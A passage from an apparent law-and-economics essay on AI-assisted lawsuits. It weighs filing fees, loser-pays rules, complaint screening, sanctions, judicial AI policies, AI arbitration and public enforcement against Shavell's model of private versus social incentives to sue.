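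Measuring the benefit would require data on what defendants do. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski used flight arrival times, rather than the outcomes of passengers' claims, to show that compensation made European airlines more punctual. None of the studies of AI and lawsuits has comparable data on how employers, landlords or credit bureaus treat people.

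## Ways to bring private and social incentives closer

A government that knew how much each kind of lawsuit changed people's behavior could charge plaintiffs for wasteful suits and pay them to bring worthwhile suits that nobody now brings. The correct charge is the gap between the private and social gains from suing, *L* + *b* + *k* − *D*. With this charge, a plaintiff's net gain would equal society's, so she would sue only when society gained. In Shavell's examples, she would pay $800 to sue over the $1,000 loss and receive $575 to sue over the $100 loss.

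Courts have a rough idea of what lawsuits cost but rarely know *D*, and Shavell proved that no general tax, subsidy or fee-shifting rule can make up for that. Making the plaintiff bear both sides' legal costs, for example, fails because she compares those costs with her own loss instead of with *D*. She would still sue over the $1,000 loss, because the $600 in legal costs is less than her loss, although *D* is only $500. She would still not sue over the $100 loss, because the $250 in legal costs is more than her loss, although *D* is $800.

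The table gives the social cost per injurer under several rules. Legal costs are $300 a side for the $1,000 loss and $125 a side for the $100 losses. The last column is for the 50-cent precaution that barely lowers the risk.

| Rule | $1,000 loss | $100 loss, precaution works well | $100 loss, precaution hardly works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | $210 | $10 | $10 |
| Plaintiff pays both sides' costs | $210 | $10 | $10 |
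| $750 fee on every suit | $200 | $10 | $10 |
| $50 subsidy for every suit | $210 | $4.50 | $32 |
| $750 fee on large claims, $50 subsidy for small ones | $200 | $4.50 | $32 |
| Loser pays | $210 | $4.50 | $32 |
| Suits only where they are worthwhile | $200 | $4.50 | $10 |

No rule matches the bottom row in every column. Varying the charge with the size of the claim gets the first two columns right but not the third. The two $100 claims differ only in how many accidents the precaution would have prevented, and a court can't tell them apart because it sees only the accident that happened.

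Shavell notes that the state should subsidize suits under a negligence rule if courts never err. The threat of a suit would be enough to make people take care, so no one would sue and the subsidy would cost nothing. But real courts make mistakes, so the subsidy would also pay for suits against careful people.

### Filing fees

Drafting a lawsuit used to take hours, which deterred some people from suing. AI has removed that deterrent, and a higher filing fee would replace it. In the earlier example of people who sue alone, AI saves $900 worth of effort and lowers the smallest claim worth bringing from $5,000 to $2,000. Raising the fee by $900 would move it back to $5,000, and the same people would sue as before. Society would still be better off than it was before AI, because each plaintiff would pay the court $900 instead of spending $900 worth of effort on drafting.

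A fee is therefore a better barrier than paperwork, but it is no better at separating good claims from bad ones. When Britain charged people to bring employment claims, the number of claims fell by more than half, but their success rate did not improve.

Refunding the filing fee to plaintiffs who win would help it deter weak claims without deterring valid small ones. If suing costs $200 before the fee, the earlier weak claim (a 5% chance of winning $20,000) is worth $800 to the plaintiff, and the valid but small one (a 90% chance of winning $1,500) is worth $1,150. A $1,200 fee with no refund stops both. If the loser bears the fee, the weak claim is worth −$340 and the valid one $1,030, so only the weak one is deterred. Winning plaintiffs in federal court can usually recover the filing fee, but a tenant still has to find the money at the start, and a landlord who ignores the judgment won't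 refund it.

Fee waivers protect poor plaintiffs but also exempt them from the screening that filing fees provide. More than a third of the self-represented plaintiffs in *The New Pro Se* had a waiver. Federal law requires judges to dismiss a suit filed with a waiver if it is frivolous or has no legal basis, which shifts the burden of screening from the plaintiff to the court.

The recent $6 rise in the federal fee is trivial compared with the saving on drafting, and no fee increase will encourage people to bring worthwhile suits they now forgo. A lower fee would help a tenant whose $1,500 claim costs too much to pursue, but a court that charged less for small claims would also have to accept more wasteful ones.

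### Making the loser pay

The best American evidence on the English rule comes from Florida, which applied it to medical malpractice claims between 1980 and 1985. In *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, Hughes and Snyder (1995) separated the rule's effect on which cases got as far as a choice between settlement and trial from its effect on what the two sides did after that. According to a later re-examination, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, previous research found that plaintiffs won more often at trial and received larger awards and settlements under the rule.

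Those results may have come from patients with weak claims dropping out, which would raise the average without helping anyone who stayed, or the same claim may have become worth more. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, a trial costs each side $15,000, and both sides agree on the odds. With a 70% chance of winning, the midpoint of the settlement range is $70,000 under the American rule and $76,000 under the English rule. With a 30% chance, it falls from $30,000 to $24,000. *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule* put bounds on the effect of the change in the mix of cases and still found that the mean and median settlement rose.

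Florida's experiment therefore supports the view that the rule favors strong claims over weak ones. It is weaker evidence of how the rule would affect plaintiffs who use chatbots, because malpractice patients usually have lawyers and large claims. A self-represented plaintiff with no savings has little to lose from an order to pay the other side's costs, while one with some savings could lose a great deal. The person with an 80% chance of winning $5,000 gains on average under the English rule, but also has a one-in-five chance of owing $12,000. Many sensible people would refuse that bet, so the rule would deter some of the suits it was supposed to encourage.

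Settlements and verdicts cannot show whether Florida's doctors became more careful. The rule also does nothing about a wasteful suit that the plaintiff is sure to win, such as the one over the $1,000 loss.

Shavell's proposal that injurers pay for the harm plus the legal costs of the victim and the court addresses a different problem, that injurers take too little care. Its effect on the number of suits depends on who receives the extra money. If the state keeps it, victims sue in the same cases as before, so neither of the two original examples changes. If the victim receives enough to cover her own costs, she sues over the $100 loss, and social cost falls from $10 to $4.50 per injurer. But she also sues when the precaution hardly works. If the payment goes to the state, the two sides can avoid it by settling privately and sharing the savings, unless the state also charges for settlements.

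### Screening complaints before anyone answers them

A court can save defendants money by having a judge read each complaint before the defendant has to respond. Suppose this reading costs the court $500 and answering a complaint costs a defendant $5,000. Of 100 complaints, 50 are hopeless. The judge dismisses 40 of those and, by mistake, five good ones. The court has spent $50,000 and the defendants have saved $225,000, a net saving of $175,000, or $35,000 for each good suit lost. The screening is worthwhile unless those five suits would have prevented more than $35,000 of harm each, on average.

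Better-written complaints are harder to screen. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm that defends companies, warns in *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* that even baseless cases may now survive initial screening and last longer. But the data so far suggest otherwise. *The New Pro Se* found that cases with signs of AI drafting were more likely than others to end before the defendant answered. AI can also summarize a long complaint for a judge in seconds, so it should reduce the work of a first reading as well as the work of writing the complaint.

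Shah and Levy note that judges already spend extra time checking these cases for frivolousness. A stricter pleading standard would save some of that time, but, like *Twombly*, it would most hurt plaintiffs whose evidence is in the defendant's files. Rule 16.1 has moved mass litigation toward earlier vetting of claims, but there is no comparable process for a single plaintiff suing a landlord.

### Sanctions and disclosure

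Unlike a fee, a sanction depends on what the plaintiff did. That makes it more precise, but it targets how the plaintiff litigates rather than whether the suit is socially worthwhile. Fake citations waste other people's time even in a worthwhile suit, and a suit with accurate citations can still prevent almost no harm.

Pennsylvania is considering the broadest rule of this kind among recent proposals. An advisory committee of the state's Supreme Court wants everyone who files a document, including people without lawyers, to certify that they have thoroughly checked any AI-generated content, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026). Penalties would range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Comments closed on November 24, and the state bar association had not taken a position by early November. Lawyers must already check what they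 sign, so the certificate would change little for them. It may mainly serve to warn people who don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

Federal rule-makers have also stalled on AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes concerns about the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI, and technology that changes faster than rules do. Officials are moving toward shelving the project. Defining AI is a serious problem for any disclosure order because legal search engines and word processors now contain the same models as chatbots, and judges learn nothing from a disclosure if nearly every filing carries it.

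Individual judges have gone ahead anyway, and ArentFox Schiff reports a growing number of standing orders that warn self-represented filers of fines or dismissal if they use generative AI. It encourages defense lawyers to use these orders. It also quotes Patrick Schiltz, chief judge of the federal district court in Minnesota, who called the surge in AI-assisted filings by people without lawyers "an existential threat to the federal courts."

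An order that discourages any use of AI is a poor response to that threat. It makes suing more laborious again without bringing private and social incentives closer. It also does the most harm to people who cannot pay a lawyer, while a company's lawyers can keep using AI and check the results.

Courts can punish particular abuses without such a rule. In an Alameda County case, self-represented plaintiffs kept submitting a video of someone reciting an absent witness's words as if it were real testimony, and the judge dismissed the suit. Saxena (2026) reports the case from a conference at Stanford in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. In Florida, appeals judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*).

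In November, another Florida appeals court went further. It prohibited a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing anything more in his case without a lawyer, after he had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A ban like this takes little effort to impose and affects only people with a record of abuse. But it can't do much to reduce the total number of AI-drafted complaints, because serial litigants did not file most of them.

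### Cheaper defense and simpler procedures

Measures that lower *b* and *k* narrow the gap without discouraging anyone from suing. If AI halved the defendant's $300 bill, a suit over the $1,000 loss would take $450 of legal work and produce $500 of deterrence, making it socially worthwhile. Even without knowing *D*, the government can be sure that the same suit is better at the lower cost, whereas a fee helps only if it stops the right suits.

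Companies are already looking for such savings. *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Stradley Ronon, advises companies to assess every such claim early and consistently, to control costs and respond fairly. ArentFox Schiff advises fighting meritless cases even when settling is cheaper, because a reputation for paying attracts more such cases.

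Cheap defense can also protect defendants who are in the wrong. The airline in the earlier example paid an extra €200 for each suit it lost, so refusing every passenger saved it money as long as fewer than 56% of them sued. If AI cut that extra cost to €50, refusing would save money as long as fewer than 83% sued. Cheaper defense also takes away one of injurers' reasons to be careful, as in Miceli's example. And both sides may spend what they save on longer filings, which is a reason to combine cheap tools with limits on length.

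A simplified online procedure lowers all three costs, so it is the only reform here that can correct both errors. Suppose a dispute costs each side $20 and the court $10. Social cost falls to $155 per injurer for the $1,000 loss and to $2.50 for the $100 loss that a good precaution would prevent. Both figures are lower than in the bottom row of the table, because those suits are now cheap as well as worthwhile. For the $100 loss that hardly anyone can prevent, social cost is $14, still above the $10 that accidents would cost if nobody sued, so even a very cheap court can attract suits that do no good.

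Germany's pilot of online proceedings for small money claims is a step toward narrowing the gap between private and social incentives to sue. Saxena reports that Florida has a chatbot that guides people without lawyers through court filings in several languages, and that other states are developing similar programs. Such a tool could help defendants who now lose debt cases by default as much as it helps plaintiffs. Shorter queues would attract more cases, which would offset some of the saving.

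### AI for judges and clerks

Judges' time is the part of litigation that is hardest to save by spending money, so AI is more valuable in a judge's office than in a law firm. The best survey of AI use by American federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), drew a random sample of 502 judges and received only 112 replies. More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Judges who use AI may have been more likely to reply, which would make these shares too high.

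Rules on judges' use of AI vary from one chambers to the next. Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that about a third of the judges surveyed allow AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter have no official policy. About 61% said they hadn't been offered training or didn't know whether they had. Saxena reports that several state judges in San Diego tried AI tools and gave up on them after getting inaccurate information.

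Mistakes have already reached court orders. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order in a civil rights case that misnamed the parties and included allegations not in the complaint. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued a ruling containing invented case law, which he blamed on a law school intern who had used ChatGPT without permission. In March 2026, a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties supplied.

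Most of the rules adopted since 2025 let AI assist a judge and stop short of letting it decide.

| Place | Measure | Limit on judges |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Judiciary's position statement, October 2026 | AI may not determine outcomes or replace a judge's reasoning; only approved tools |
| New York | Court system's AI policy | Training before use; only vetted tools |
| New York | Senate bill S.10741, introduced November 2026 | Citing invented law would count as misconduct |
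| California | Model policy, 2025 | Covers court staff, and judges only outside deciding cases; a court may ban generative AI |
| U.S. federal courts | Interim guidance | Courts should consider defining the tasks for which they allow AI |

The English statement also requires the responsible judge to check and approve anything AI produces, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Judges there have tested AI on summaries, transcripts, redaction and chronologies. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, uses the judiciary's own chatbot to check his finished judgments for inconsistencies, but hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would go too far. The Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, supports AI more strongly and predicted in a May 2026 speech, published by the Courts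 and Tribunals Judiciary, that it would bring faster justice at a more proportionate cost.

The sponsor of the New York bill, state senator Michelle Hinchey, wants the State Commission on Judicial Conduct to investigate invented authorities and decide on discipline. The bill does not forbid judges to use AI, so it is narrower than the headline of the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) suggests. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session, and the commission has said only that it is reviewing it. California Courts (2025) offered its policy as an optional template for courts, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described the federal guidance in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley.

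Accuracy matters for deterrence as well as for fairness. Suppose a court holds 90% of careless people and 10% of careful people liable for a $10,000 loss. Being careful then saves a person who gets sued $8,000 on average. If a faster procedure holds 75% of careless people and 25% of careful people liable, being careful saves only $5,000, so *D* falls along with the cost of the case. But a faster procedure should be compared with judges as they now work. Panelists at the Stanford conference described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and courts where three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer. An AI system that read every document in those cases could well make fewer mistakes than a judge with three minutes per case.

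Even if AI were more accurate, its decisions could still be challenged as less legitimate. People may accept a loss more readily from a judge who has listened to them and has to answer for the decision. Judges also make law when they settle a new question, and voters who dislike that law can at least find out who made it. These are good reasons to keep judges in charge of hard or novel cases, but they are weaker reasons to oppose AI when the alternative is a default judgment that nobody has examined.

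### AI arbitration

Arbitration can narrow the gap in some disputes, because the parties can agree to let an AI decide. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on documents, with a human arbitrator reviewing the result. When two companies both want a quick answer about a late delivery, they have good reason to choose the cheapest reliable procedure, and their private interest is close to society's.

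Cheaper decisions could make settlements in mass arbitration depend more on the merits of each consumer claim. With $2,000 in fees at stake on each $200 demand, a company would pay almost as much to settle a baseless claim as a valid one. If an AI decision cost the company $50 instead, it would pay up to $150 to settle a claim with an even chance of winning and up to $50 to settle a baseless one. Valid claims would settle for about what they were worth, and settlements of baseless ones would no longer cover the cost of signing up clients.

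Consent to AI arbitration is a problem in consumer contracts because the company writes the arbitration clause and would choose the system, and customers rarely read the terms. A private award also sets no precedent and may never become public, so others may learn nothing even from a thousand identical awards against one company. Someone other than the company would need to select and test the arbitrator.

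### Replacing many suits with a few

Shavell suggested in 1981 that some institutions are responses to the two problems he identified, too few suits and too many. Class actions and small-claims courts encourage suits that people would otherwise not bring. Workers' compensation and no-fault car insurance keep suits out of court by paying injured people regardless of who was to blame.

A class action lets one plaintiff sue for everyone with the same complaint. If 1,000 customers have each lost $100, separate suits at $125 a side would cost $250,000 in total. One suit that costs each side $20,000 comes to $40 per customer, and a lawyer who gets a third of the $100,000 award earns $33,000 for $20,000 of work. The company pays for all the harm it did, at less than a fifth of the legal cost. Since AI makes individual claims cheap, a company that bans class actions in its contracts may now face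 the separate suits instead, and society bears the legal costs of each one. However, combining claims does not raise *D*, and it works better for an overcharge that affects every customer in the same way than for deposit disputes, where landlords have different reasons for keeping the money.

Public enforcement can replace victims' suits entirely. In the example where a $1 precaution prevents nine accidents in ten, 1,000 injurers face suits that cost $2,500 in all. An agency could instead inspect 20 injurers a year at $50 each, for $1,000, and fine anyone without the precaution $60. The expected fine is $1.20, so every injurer takes the $1 precaution. Inspecting ten injurers and doubling the fine would work as well for half the money. Unlike a plaintiff, the agency also has no reason to pursue injurers over the 50-cent precaution that hardly works, if it can tell which precautions are effective.

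However, inspectors can check whether a heater has a safety valve, but not whether a manager passed over a worker because of her race. The worker is the one who knows that. Agency enforcement also depends on who is in government. If the US retreat from consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025 explains part of that year's rise in self-represented suits, some of those suits are replacing agency enforcement, and a higher fee on them would again remove the legal threat to companies.

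No-fault insurance is best suited to accidents that lawsuits do little to prevent. Shavell doubts that liability does much for road safety, which makes car accidents the obvious candidate. The injured driver's own insurer would pay her $20,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and neither side would spend $6,000 arguing about who was careless. If he is wrong, the savings would come with more crashes. Workers' compensation reduces that kind of risk when insurers charge more to employers with worse accident records, which gives employers a reason to be careful without a lawsuit.
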